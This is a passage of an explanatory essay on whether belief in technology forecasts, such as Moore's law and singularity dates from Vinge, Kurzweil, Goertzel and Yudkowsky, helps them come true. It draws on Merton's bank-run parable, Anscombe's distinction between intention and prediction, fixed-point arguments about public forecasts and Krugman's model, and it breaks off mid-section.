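# Does belief in a predicted technological future help bring it about?

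## What it means for a belief about the future to matter

A forecast is a statement that something will happen, usually by a certain date. Belief in a forecast can help make it come true. For example, if a bank is forecast to fail, depositors who believe the forecast withdraw their money, and enough withdrawals will empty the bank. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which have no effect on the comet. He argued that public predictions about human affairs become part of the situation they describe.

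Belief can affect the future of a technology more than it can affect an eclipse, but less than it can affect a bank run. People can't build a machine until someone knows how, and belief doesn't change the physics. But people decide how hard to try partly based on what they expect. Each technology has an underlying trend, meaning the course that physics, costs, demand and accumulated know-how would give it if nobody believed any forecast about it. How far belief can move events away from that course is an open question.

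### Merton's bank and real banks

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a "false definition of the situation" that provokes behaviour which makes it come true. His example is a fictional bank in 1932, which is prosperous when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. More and more depositors queue to withdraw their money, and within two days the bank really is insolvent. Merton was explicit that it would otherwise have survived for many years. In a footnote he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that the prediction fails.

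The requirement that the belief start out false is hard to apply to technology, because nobody can check today whether a forecast for 2045 is false. The sociologist Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, dealt with a similar difficulty by asking what would have happened under a different belief. By this test, a self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people believed it and would not have come true otherwise. A self-defeating forecast fails because people believed it and acted to prevent or delay what it foretold. Biggs added that, in the self-fulfilling case, at least some of the people involved must wrongly think that their belief merely reflected the facts. This condition seems too strict for technology. Engineers who work to a published schedule may know that their effort keeps it true, but the forecast has still changed when the technology arrives.

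Real banks seldom fail in the way Merton described. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to search historical newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. A run was associated with a rise of 38 percentage points in a bank's chance of failing that year, compared with an ordinary annual rate of 0.89%, but the danger fell mostly on banks that were already in trouble. Once a run began, a bank in the weakest tenth by financial health had a 59% chance of failing, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed. Strong banks survived by raising new money from their owners, borrowing from other banks, or temporarily suspending withdrawals.

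The closest real cases to Merton's parable are 53 runs that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion. Only 11% of them, about six, ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. Six is a small sample, but the same researchers reached a similar result using a different method, described in Liberty Street Economics (2024), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A run is a plausible cause of a failure only if the bank lost a lot of deposits, its assets turned out to be worth a fair amount afterwards, and its accounts had not already shown that it was likely to fail. More than 80% of the failures before federal deposit insurance did not meet these conditions.

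As Correia and colleagues point out, an insolvent bank can keep paying its depositors for a while, so a run may determine when the bank fails even if it would have failed anyway. Belief may similarly have affected the timing of a technology that was already coming.

### The counterfactual test

Biggs proposed testing whether a belief matters by changing it, leaving everything else as it was, and seeing whether the outcome changes. In a medical version of this test, doctors give one group of patients a painkiller openly and give another group the same drug through a drip without telling them. Since both groups get the same drug, any extra relief in the first group comes from believing in the treatment.

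Belief about when a technology will arrive matters if changing the date people expect, with the physics, costs and know-how held fixed, would change the date it arrives. If everybody had expected a machine to arrive ten years earlier than they did, and it would still have arrived on the same day, belief did not matter. If it would have arrived two years sooner, belief mattered somewhat. The earlier expected date might also have frightened people into obstructing the machine, in which case belief would have delayed it.

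Nobody can rerun history without a forecast to see whether it mattered, and a forecaster's good record, taken alone, is weak evidence on whether the forecasts had any effect. Suppose the price of some component halves every two years for reasons unrelated to anyone's expectations. People who watch the price will come to expect more halvings, and their expectations will match the price for decades, just as they would if the expectations were driving it. Biggs calls this kind of belief an "inductively derived prophecy" because it follows from the facts and has no effect on them. Such beliefs are common, which is why people caught up in a self-fulfilling prophecy so easily mistake it for an inductive one. As Merton observed, the prophet can always cite the course of events as proof that he was right from the beginning.

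There are imperfect ways around the problem. An experimenter can plant a belief in randomly chosen people. A historian can look for a belief that had no basis in fact, such as the faith of Charles Ponzi's customers in 1920. Ponzi never tried to trade the international postal coupons he claimed to profit from, but about twenty thousand people invested with him in July of that year. Economists who study bank failures have often predicted them from balance sheets and economic shocks, then treated self-fulfilling panic as a possible cause of the rest. This is a rough guide at best, because the remaining failures may have other causes that nobody measured, and the method misses any panic that a poor balance sheet provoked.

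For a belief to bring about an outcome, the belief must cause an action and the action must cause the outcome, and it is easy to show one of these and assume the other. In one of Merton's cases, white trade unionists in the United States barred Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. The excluded workers, short of jobs, then took work from employers whose staff were on strike. Merton reported that this strikebreaking virtually disappeared where unions admitted Black workers. This is good evidence that exclusion caused strikebreaking, but weaker evidence that unionists excluded Black workers because they believed them to be strikebreakers.

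Biggs raised that doubt about Merton's parallel claim on unequal schooling. White Americans' belief that Black Americans were less intelligent may have been a rationalization for hatred and fear, in which case correcting the belief would not have improved Black Americans' schooling. Similarly, a company that cites a forecast to justify a new factory may have wanted the factory anyway. To show that belief changed when a technology arrived, one has to show both that the forecast changed what people did and that their actions changed the arrival date.

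### What belief could change, and whose belief counts

Belief could affect whether a technology arrives at all, when it arrives, or what form it takes. It can affect one of these without affecting the others, as it does with banks. If a technology is useful and physically possible, somebody will probably try it sooner or later, so belief is less likely to determine whether it ever exists. The exceptions are likely to be projects that need one enormous commitment that nobody would drift into. Timing looks easier to change. Form includes which of several designs wins and who controls it, and belief might have large effects on these without changing when the technology arrives.

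A belief can have these effects only by changing what people do. Most obviously, investors who expect a technology soon will fund laboratories and factories that they would otherwise refuse to pay for. Beliefs also influence which fields students choose and lead researchers to persist with problems they think are close to being solved. Shared expectations help firms coordinate, so that a toolmaker has its tool ready when the manufacturer needs it. Companies and governments hurry when they expect a competitor to get there first. Officials can slow a technology by restricting it if they expect harm, or speed it up by removing obstacles if they expect benefits.

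Belief in a prediction can help bring it about through some channels and hinder it through others, so even the direction of the overall effect is uncertain without looking at a particular case. A prediction that a technology will arrive soon might attract investors but also alarm regulators. Customers who expect a far better machine next year also have a reason not to buy this year's, and the maker then loses income that would have paid for developing the better one.

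The effect of a belief depends heavily on who holds it. Research on the Chicago banking panic of 1932, which Biggs identifies as the setting of Merton's parable, indicates that solvent banks survived because large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances, kept their confidence in them. Their confidence mattered more than the crowd's fear. Technology forecasts also reach several groups with this kind of influence. Researchers decide what to work on, investors decide what to fund, and officials can subsidize or forbid. The general public mostly has an indirect influence, as voters and customers. A famous forecast could therefore have no effect, while an obscure one could have a large effect if a few hundred influential people took it seriously.

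### Moore's law and the singularity

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, usually given as two years. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the number had been doubling every year and projected that this would continue for at least another decade. In 1975 he revised the interval to about two years, a pace that multiplies the count roughly a thousandfold in twenty years. Despite its name, Moore's law is not a law of nature. It describes what engineers had achieved, and chip companies came to use it as a target when planning future work.

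The singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and technical change becomes too fast to foresee. The statistician Good (1965) gave the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, in a runaway process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early, so he was advocating the machine as well as predicting it.

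The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, stood by those dates. The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, conversing well enough to be indistinguishable from a person, and that the singularity would follow around 2045.

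Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, comes largely from a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts, a group that studies such forecasts, reconstructs in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He estimated the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by the mid-2040s. The new computers produced in one year would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts found it unclear why a factor of a billion should mark the singularity, since Kurzweil expected a year's output to match all human brains by the early 2030s.

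Vinge also based his predicted window for the singularity largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. If belief in Moore's law helped keep chips improving on schedule, both men's dates already include some of that effect.

### Two opposed positions

At one extreme is the view that technological trends continue whether or not anyone believes in them. Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that competition would drive it, because each advance in automation gives such an economic or military advantage that a country which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. Kurzweil has also argued that such trends do not depend on belief. Vinge did think people could influence the form the singularity takes, by setting initial conditions that make it less hostile to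 them. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, but admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious.

At the other extreme is the view that people create the trend by committing their work and money to it because they think the next step is coming. A forecast that enough of the right people share then helps cause what it describes, as the rumour did in Merton's example of a bank run. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel took a similar position when he proposed that a singularity might be ten years away if people seriously tried for it.

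Both positions have to account for belief and for what is technically possible. Engineers cannot make a transistor smaller just by believing they can. Even Vinge's argument relies on belief, because competitors would not race for an advantage they did not expect to exist. His argument works only if anyone who looked at the technology would form much the same belief, whatever the forecasters had published.

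The remaining dispute is whether belief in a distant date for a technology's arrival has any effect beyond that of the ordinary expectation that next year's product will sell. A chip company may need only the ordinary expectation to build its next factory. If every step pays for itself in that way, the technology would arrive at almost the same time without the long-range forecast. But if some steps are worth taking only for people who trust that later steps will follow, the absence of the forecast could delay the technology by years.

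## Accepting a forecast and adopting a goal

Two engineers may agree that the number of components on a chip will double in the next two years and mean different things by it. One expects the doubling to happen and has accepted a forecast, which will turn out true or false, while the other has undertaken to make it happen and has adopted a goal, which he will achieve or fail to achieve.

Adopting a goal leads directly to action, while accepting a forecast leads to action only if the person has some other motive. Someone who thinks that a machine will arrive in 2045 whatever anybody does has no reason to work on it. She may still buy shares in the company she expects to build it, and the company may use her money to build it sooner.

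### The shopping list

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration of the difference in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might match word for word. If the shopper's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't put it right by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and he should correct it.

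Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. The detective fixes a mismatch by changing his list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains, while the shopper has to change what is in the basket. Since the philosopher John Searle took up the example in 1975, many writers have credited Anscombe with a contrast between beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* objects that she mentioned neither, and was distinguishing knowing what happens by observing it from knowing it by intentionally doing it. Searle's broader use still helps with published dates, which can work like either list.

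Anscombe added that it makes no difference whether the man wrote the shopping list himself or his wife gave it to him. Her list would be an order and his own would express an intention, but if the list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is his either way. Similarly, a date can be a goal for engineers who had no part in choosing it.

But if no shop in town has any butter, the shopper has done nothing wrong. Likewise, if a company fails to build a machine because the machine is physically impossible, its mistake was a belief about the world. So a sensible goal also depends on a modest forecast that the thing can be done.

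### Evidence, missed dates and reasons

Suppose the battery for a planned electric aircraft needs two more years of work than expected. A forecaster should push back her predicted date for the aircraft by up to two years, depending on how much delay she had already allowed for. A manager who has adopted the original date as a goal will first ask whether more staff, a different battery or a shorter range would make it possible to meet that date. He should abandon it only if meeting it is not worth the money and effort. He also has to consider whether the aircraft would be worth having, which matters to the forecaster only if it affects what other people will do.

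If the date passes with no aircraft, the forecast was false, and the forecaster should ask what was wrong with her method. The manager has also failed, but he may have good reason to keep trying, like a runner who has just missed a four-minute mile.

People can be tempted to defend a doubtful forecast as though it had been a goal. In *Singularity Objections*, a set of replies to critics posted on a mailing list, McCabe (2008) listed the complaint that people always seem to predict big changes within their own lifetimes. McCabe suggested replying that the singularity would be a worthwhile goal even if it took thousands of years. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, which was about the date. McCabe also wrote in the list that the singularity "will only happen when we go out and make it happen", and that even the Second World War had not slowed technology down. These claims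 are compatible, but the first makes people's choices sound decisive and the second makes them sound nearly irrelevant.

Anscombe herself separated intentions from predictions by how the speaker justifies them. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, explains this using the sentence "I am going to fail this exam". A student who means this as a prediction will, if asked why, offer evidence, such as having failed every other exam in the course. If he intends to fail, he will offer something he finds attractive about failing, such as annoying his parents.

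Some answers fall in between. The student might say that he always does what he wants. This is evidence that he will fail, but only if he already intends to. A company gives the same sort of answer when it defends a launch date by saying it has met all its previous ones.

### Goertzel's ten years and Kurzweil's 2045

Ben Goertzel has spent much of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In 2006 he gave a talk called *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really, Really Try*, and he published a written version in 2010. Goertzel distinguished his ten years from Kurzweil's date of 2045. He was estimating how fast a properly funded effort could go, while Kurzweil was extrapolating from existing trends.

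Both numbers could therefore be right. If existing trends lead to a singularity in 2045, and a serious effort begun in 2010 would have produced one by 2020, then trying harder could have brought the date forward by 25 years. Accepting both numbers means accepting a much bolder claim about the power of human choice than accepting either one alone.

Goertzel's ten-year figure is still a forecast, but it is conditional on a certain level of effort. It becomes a goal only when someone commits to making that effort, which is what he wanted his audience to do.

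To encourage them, Goertzel told a story about the mathematician George Dantzig. As a graduate student at Berkeley in 1939, Dantzig arrived late to a statistics class and copied down two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. He found them harder than usual but handed in solutions some days later. Both were well-known unsolved problems. Goertzel's moral was that Dantzig succeeded partly because nobody had told him the problems were too hard, and that people who assume something is impossible guarantee that they will fail.

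The story is true, but it is weak evidence, since people retell it only because Dantzig succeeded. Nobody collects stories about students who mistook an unsolved problem for homework and got nowhere. Without knowing how many such students there were, one can't say how much Dantzig's mistaken belief improved his chances. He was also exceptionally able, and later invented the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under a set of constraints. Perhaps he would have solved the problems even knowing they were unsolved, if he had decided to try.

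The claim about impossibility is more or less right for anything that takes deliberate work, since people rarely attempt what they are sure can't be done. But it supports much less than Goertzel needed. It is a reason not to assume that AGI is impossible, and someone who expects AGI in eighty years doesn't assume that. It also applies only to the person making the assumption, since another laboratory can still succeed if one gives up.

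The ten years Goertzel gave in his 2006 talk ended in 2016, and the ten years in the 2010 written version ended in 2020, both without a singularity. He can fairly reply that the funding he had called for never came. A builder who says a house will take six months if somebody pays for it isn't proved wrong when nobody pays. It was also reasonable for the figure to still be ten years in 2010, because construction time is counted from when the work starts.

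Someone could have defended a two-year estimate just as well with the same reply, so the missed dates are almost no evidence about whether ten years was realistic. To make the estimate testable, Goertzel would have had to say in advance how much money counted as really trying and what a partly funded project should achieve in its first few years.

### Working for the singularity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, explicitly tried to turn the forecast into a goal. At the time, "Singularitarian" meant someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined the word to mean someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and "who works to that end". Believing that the singularity was possible or probable was not enough. He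 suggested a rough scale that gave 25% for helping when the chance arises, 50% for looking for chances to help, and 80% for making plans and creating opportunities.

He also wanted each of his followers to hold the goal independently, so that if all the others died in an accident, the survivor would carry on. This is a demanding standard, and meeting it would make the movement's efforts depend unusually little on what other people believed.

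Yudkowsky also predicted that somebody would eventually create a superintelligence, whatever safeguards were in place, unless a disaster happened first. He particularly feared a war fought with nanotechnology, machines built at the scale of molecules. He thought people could choose only whether a superintelligence or a superweapon came first. His goal was therefore to affect when and in what order these technologies arrived, so he could regard their arrival as almost inevitable without concluding that his work was pointless.

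In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) said he wanted to "solidify our mental speculations into positive goals". He announced the plan on New Year's Day 2000 with a target date of 2010, "assuming we get started soon". After the Singularity Institute opened that July, he kept the goal but added a note that much of the plan was obsolete, including its idea of starting an AI industry.

Yudkowsky later came to think that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and he campaigned to stop people from building one. He still expected that someone would build it unless they were prevented. His forecast had changed much less than his goal, so the strength of a person's belief in a coming technology does not show whether they will try to hasten it or stop it.

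### Views that blur the line

The discussion so far has treated accepting a forecast and adopting a goal as separate attitudes that one person may or may not combine. Some philosophers have argued that they can be harder to separate, because expecting to succeed sometimes helps make success possible.

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the philosopher and psychologist William James argued that faith in a fact can help create the fact. In an earlier essay he had described a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap. The climber jumps well if he is confident, but if he doubts himself, he hesitates until he is exhausted, then jumps in despair and falls. James concluded that the climber would be wise to believe he can make the jump, even though he has no evidence that he can.

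The example works only for leaps near the limit of the climber's ability. He couldn't cross a fifty-metre gap however confident he was, and he could cross a one-metre gap while doubting himself. The example also depends on the assumption that confidence improves performance. Psychologists have tested this by planting predictions in people, and it could be false where overconfidence makes people careless.

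Another of James's examples is closer to the situation of an industry. A few bandits can rob a whole train because they can count on each other, while each passenger fears that if he resists, nobody will join him. If the passengers all believed that the others would resist, they would resist too, and nobody would try to rob trains. A private resolution to be brave is not enough, because each passenger needs a forecast about the others before resisting makes sense.

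The philosopher David Velleman went further in *Practical Reflection* (1989), arguing that an intention is a kind of self-fulfilling belief. On his account, people want to understand what they are doing, and one way to do so is to act as they expect to. If I come to believe that I will go for a walk this afternoon, my wish to understand my own behaviour gives me a motive to go. I may not have enough evidence for the belief when I form it, but once I have formed it, I have good evidence that it is true.

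Velleman's theory is more plausible for a walk than for a new technology. My belief that I will go for a walk is reliable because very little could stop me. A laboratory director who believes that she will build AGI by 2035 acquires a motive to work on it, but that motive does not provide the missing discoveries or other people's cooperation. The theory therefore applies, at most, to her intention to try.

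In *Believing In*, Salamon (2024), a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, distinguished the two attitudes but used the word "believe" for both. She had asked volunteers to write down something they believed, expecting predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". She came to think they were using a different and equally useful concept. She compared predictions to bets on outcomes that the belief does not affect. Believing *in* something is more like contributing to a Kickstarter campaign, in which a project goes ahead if enough people pledge money. People who believe in a bakery are investing in it and think that further investment will pay off.

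Some good reasons for believing in a project would therefore be bad reasons for a prediction. People should prefer to believe in good projects over bad ones, and should often do so publicly, since others may be waiting to see whether there is enough support.

One reviewer of the essay thought the new concept might be unnecessary. He suggested that believing in a project combines an ordinary belief that investing in it will have good results with a public commitment. This seems largely correct, but it doesn't undermine the point about technology. When a well-known founder declares her belief in a project, her public commitment may lead others to invest even if they learn nothing new about whether the project will work.

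### Committing to something unlikely

James and Velleman both seem to suggest that people who want to achieve something should expect to achieve it. A natural reply is that people can work wholeheartedly towards a goal while thinking they will probably fail. Salamon reports learning to do this by spending about twenty hours on difficult games, trying her hardest to win while knowing that she probably wouldn't. She also describes aiming to finish a hard email in three hours. The aim helps her decide how long to spend on each sentence, even though she predicts that interruptions and new confusions will make the email take longer.

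Speaks discusses a similar case from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A man presses hard with his pen, trying to make ten carbon copies at once, and doesn't know whether he is succeeding until he checks. If all ten come out, he has made them intentionally, though he never believed he would succeed. He only had to believe he was doing something towards making them.

Anscombe held, however, that nobody can do something in order to achieve a result while accepting that the result won't follow. A person can therefore intend a result they think unlikely, as long as they aren't certain they will fail. James's climber needs enough resolve to jump properly, and perhaps he can find it even if he puts his chances at one in three.

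Anyone with a goal and a pessimistic forecast should use both. A company that aims for 2030 but expects 2033 can keep working to the earlier date, but it should borrow enough money to last until the later one. Some philosophers, following Kant, have assigned predicting and deciding to separate standpoints, so that a person who predicts their own choices is evading responsibility for them. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues against this separation. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, also defends taking predictions of one's own voluntary conduct into account, because imperfect people have a duty to manage the ways they are likely to go wrong.

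If commitment doesn't require optimism, whether a gloomier forecast reduces effort depends on how close people are to giving up. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and would be worth $20 billion if it succeeded. Ignoring delay and risk aversion, it is worth funding at any chance of success above 5%. An investor whose estimate falls from 60% to 10% should still fund it, while one whose estimate falls from 10% to 2% should not, although the first drop is much larger. A gloomier forecast is more likely to stop a project that needs several investors, because each has to consider whether the others will pay, as the passengers on James's train had to consider whether the others would rise.

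### When a prediction is reflexive

Philosophers of science call a prediction reflexive if making it known affects whether it comes true. Roger Buck gave a careful definition in *Reflexive Predictions* (1963). His main condition was that the prediction would have been true instead of false, or false instead of true, if it had spread more or less widely. People also had to believe the prediction and act on it, and something about how it spread, or what followed, had to be abnormal or at least unexpected by somebody involved.

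This last condition seems intended to exclude routine announcements. A poster giving the date of a concert helps to bring the concert about, but nobody finds this puzzling. For technology, the condition is too strict, as is Biggs's requirement that somebody misunderstand the process, because both would exclude a schedule that an industry knowingly works to keep.

George Romanos, replying to Buck in 1973, counted a prediction as reflexive whenever the way it was formulated and spread helped cause it to come true or false. On this view, reflexive predictions do not require human belief. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum had already described a computer that predicts a missile will miss its target and sends the missile new instructions, which make it change course and hit.

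Buck's main condition fits forecasts with dates poorly. Suppose someone forecasts AGI by 2045. It would have arrived in 2044 if nobody had believed the forecast, but it arrives in 2038 because many people did. Belief brought AGI forward by six years, but it did not make the forecast true, since the forecast would have been true anyway. A forecast of AGI by 2030 would have been false either way, but might have had the same effect. So belief can greatly affect the arrival of a technology without any forecast being self-fulfilling.

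By the 1970s, philosophers had concluded that reflexive predictions pose only minor or avoidable problems. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, argued that they had concluded this too quickly. He thought they had understood the phenomenon too narrowly, and redescribed it in terms of probability. If publishing a forecast raises the chance of AGI by 2045 from 40% to 55%, publication has had an effect, even if nobody could ever show that AGI arrived because of it. This account suits technology better because it includes forecasts that influence an outcome without deciding it.

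It is less clear whether evidence can justify believing a reflexive prediction. Evidence about physics and costs is not enough if the outcome also depends on how people respond to the prediction, but there may be evidence about their response too. A depositor in Merton's parable who sees a long queue outside the bank has an excellent reason to expect it to fail.

A forecast that would come true if people believed it is called a fixed point, and the difficulty arises when there is more than one. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2035 if everybody expected 2035, and in 2045 if everybody expected 2045. Before anyone has formed an expectation, the evidence favours neither date. An influential person who announces 2035 is then partly choosing the date, and would mislead people if she said the evidence pointed to it. Velleman thinks a person may settle what she will do by forming a belief about it. But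 an influential person has less right to settle what an industry will do this way, because other people will do most of the work and will lose their money if the industry responds less strongly than she said it would.

### Telling which attitude a speaker holds

Suppose a robot maker announces, "By 2032, our robots will be doing the laundry in a million homes." The sentence is worded as a forecast, as AI companies' goals with target dates often are.

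The company's reasons for its statement can help show whether it is making a forecast or has adopted a goal. If it cites advance orders and a falling rate of dropped shirts, it is at least offering a forecast. If it talks about how much time families would save, it is explaining why it has adopted a goal. Its response to bad news can also help distinguish the two. If the robots were learning to fold at half the planned speed, a forecaster would announce a later year or a smaller number of homes, whereas a company pursuing a goal might double the size of the team working on folding and leave the announcement alone.

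The company can easily state a forecast it doesn't believe, so its spending is better evidence of what it expects than its answers are. If it has ordered motors for 300,000 robots and arranged loans it could repay by selling that many, then 300,000 is probably its forecast, and a million is its goal or its advertising.

To distinguish an honest goal from a deceptive forecast, Salamon asked whether a chief executive's words would still have their intended effect if the audience could see how they were chosen. Perhaps the robot maker chose 2032 because a competitor had promised 2033. Investors who learned this might still back an ambitious project. But if they would withdraw their money because they had thought the date came from the engineers, the company was relying on them to mistake its goal for a forecast.

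That mistake can affect the outcome. A supplier who takes the announcement as a forecast might build a factory to make motors for a million robots. This would make motors cheaper and more plentiful, and the company would be more likely to reach its goal. The company would therefore have little incentive to correct him. If the robots still can't fold shirts in 2032, he will have a factory that nobody needs.

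## When a published forecast can make itself true

Suppose people expect a machine to arrive in F years and, given that expectation, it actually arrives in T years. The response function T = R(F) gives T for each F. Its slope is how many years the actual date moves when the expected date moves by one year.

Suppose a hypothetical machine arrives in T = 12 + 0.4F years when people expect it in F years. If they expect it in 30 years, it arrives in 24. If they expect it in 20, it arrives in 20, so 20 is the fixed point. If someone persuades everybody to expect it in 10 years instead of 20, it arrives in 16, four years sooner than it otherwise would have. Her forecast is still wrong by six years, and anyone who later checks her record will probably notice that error but not that her forecast made the machine arrive earlier.

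If the slope is zero, the machine follows the underlying trend and arrives in 20 years whatever people think. The slope is negative if expecting the machine soon alarms people into obstructing it. With T = 28 - 0.4F, for example, a believed forecast of 10 years delays the machine's arrival to 24 years.

| Believed years to arrival | Actual years if T = 12 + 0.4F | Actual years if T = 20 | Actual years if T = 28 - 0.4F |
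|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 24 | 20 | 16 |

All three rules give the same answer when people believe 20, so a correct forecast of 20 is no evidence about whether belief helped, hindered or did nothing.

A forecast's effect also depends on what people would have believed without it. Suppose they would have expected the machine in 25 years. With T = 12 + 0.4F, it would then have taken 22 years, and a believed forecast of exactly 20 brings it forward by two. With T = 28 - 0.4F, it would have taken 18 years, and the same forecast delays it by two. In both cases the forecast comes true only because people believed it, so a self-fulfilling forecast can delay a technology as well as speed it up.

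A single slope also hides differences between groups. Perhaps the 0.4 is the sum of 0.3 from investors, 0.2 from researchers and -0.1 from officials. If everyone starts out expecting 20 years and only the investors come to expect 10, the machine arrives in 17 years, but if only the officials come to expect 10, it arrives in 21.

### Whether a correct public forecast exists

Merton's work on self-fulfilling prophecies prompted a worry about social science. If people react to every published prediction, perhaps none can be right. Two papers from 1954 answered this, one by Herbert Simon and the other, *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani. Simon considered an election poll that changes how people vote. Grunberg and Modigliani considered a commodity whose suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect, so publishing a price forecast changes the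 price.

Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that both papers concluded a correct public forecast exists if the response to it is continuous (has no jumps) and bounded (stays within fixed limits).

A graph shows why this works for dates. A curve plots the machine's actual arrival date against the date people believe it will arrive, and a diagonal line marks where the two are equal. If the machine will arrive within 100 years whatever people believe, the curve can't be below the diagonal at the left edge, where people expect it immediately, because the machine can't arrive in less than zero years. At the right edge, where people expect it in 100 years, the curve can't be above the diagonal. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point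 theorem, which extends the result to several quantities at once.

Both conditions matter. If T = F + 5, perhaps because people relax whenever they think they have time, the curve is continuous but has no upper limit, and the machine always arrives five years later than forecast. The arrival date also has no upper limit if the technology might never arrive. A forecaster can get round this by publishing the probability that it will arrive by 2045, which always lies between 0 and 1.

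Continuity fails if, for example, officials impose a ban when people expect the machine within 15 years and otherwise do nothing. Suppose the machine takes 30 years with the ban and 10 without it. Then T = 30 if F is at most 15, and T = 10 if F is greater than 15, so no published forecast can be right if people believe it. A forecaster could still be right in private, by writing "10 years" in her diary while the public expects 20.

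Such a sharp jump is probably rare, since different governments would become alarmed at different dates. Suppose instead that the actual date falls steadily from 30 years to 10 as the believed date rises from 10 to 20, so that T = 50 - 2F over that range. A forecast of 16 years and eight months would then be correct, but it is very hard to find. A forecaster who says 16 gets 18, and if she corrects herself to 18 she gets 14. Each correction doubles the error, until her forecast leaves the range. With T = 12 + 0.4F, correcting the forecast in the same way works well. Starting from 10, she would get 16, then 18.4, then about 19.4, approaching the correct forecast of 20 without working out the response function.

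If she can't correct herself in this way, Palacio-Vera points out, she would have to know the whole response, including how far people will believe her, and the correct forecast is different for each degree of belief. Suppose people currently expect the machine in 30 years and move only halfway towards whatever she publishes. With T = 12 + 0.4F, the correct forecast is then 22.5 years instead of 20. People who hear it come to expect the machine in 26.25 years, and it arrives in 22.5.

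Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction lie in making a correct private prediction. That seems too optimistic, because a public forecaster has to know much more. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found a limit on the existence result. In an economy of traders facing uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast might not exist unless it used only a very narrow class of data, even when the economy was otherwise well behaved.

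Some philosophers rejected Simon's argument altogether. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) set out to refute his result, which threatened a popular argument that social science differs fundamentally from physics. Critics also objected that his use of continuous variables was unjustified, presumably because people cast whole votes. The objection is correct but makes little practical difference. If each person's reaction has only a tiny effect, some forecast will be right to within a tiny error, which is accurate enough for predicting when a technology will arrive.

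Whether the slope is positive or negative depends on how people respond to each other. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be crowded are hermits. In his model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, she can make a correct public forecast even when no correct private one is possible, because her announcement determines what people will do.

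### Two forecasts that would both come true

By the existence theorem, at least one forecast is correct, but there may be several. Suppose a machine needs parts from many firms, and each will invest only if it expects the machine fairly soon. If the firms expect it within 15 years (F ≤ 15), they invest and it arrives in 10 (T = 10). If they expect it later, they wait and it arrives in 30 (T = 30). Forecasts of 10 and 30 years would therefore both be correct.

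Either forecast, 10 years or 30, would come true if published, so even a forecaster who knew the physics and costs perfectly could not work out from them which to publish.

This example shows how misleading a measured slope can be. If the expected wait falls from 30 years to 20, the machine arrives no sooner, and a historian who studied that change would conclude that belief has no effect. But if the expected wait then falls from 16 years to 15, the machine arrives 20 years sooner.

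### Krugman's model of history and expectations

In *History vs. Expectations* (1989, final version 1991), Krugman asked what determines which of two self-consistent outcomes occurs. Most economists who had considered the question thought history did, as when an early accident locks an industry into one technology. Others thought expectations did. In the "Big Push" theory of economic development, for example, which Paul Rosenstein-Rodan proposed in 1943, firms invest if they expect other firms to invest, so policymakers need to convince them all that the others will.

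Krugman built a model in which either history or expectations could be decisive. Workers choose between an old industry, where pay is always 1, and a new industry, where pay rises with the number of people working there. The new industry would pay less than 1 if nobody worked there, so nobody would want to be the first to join. If everybody worked there, it would pay more than 1, so nobody would want to leave. The two industries pay the same at a break-even share of workers somewhere in between.

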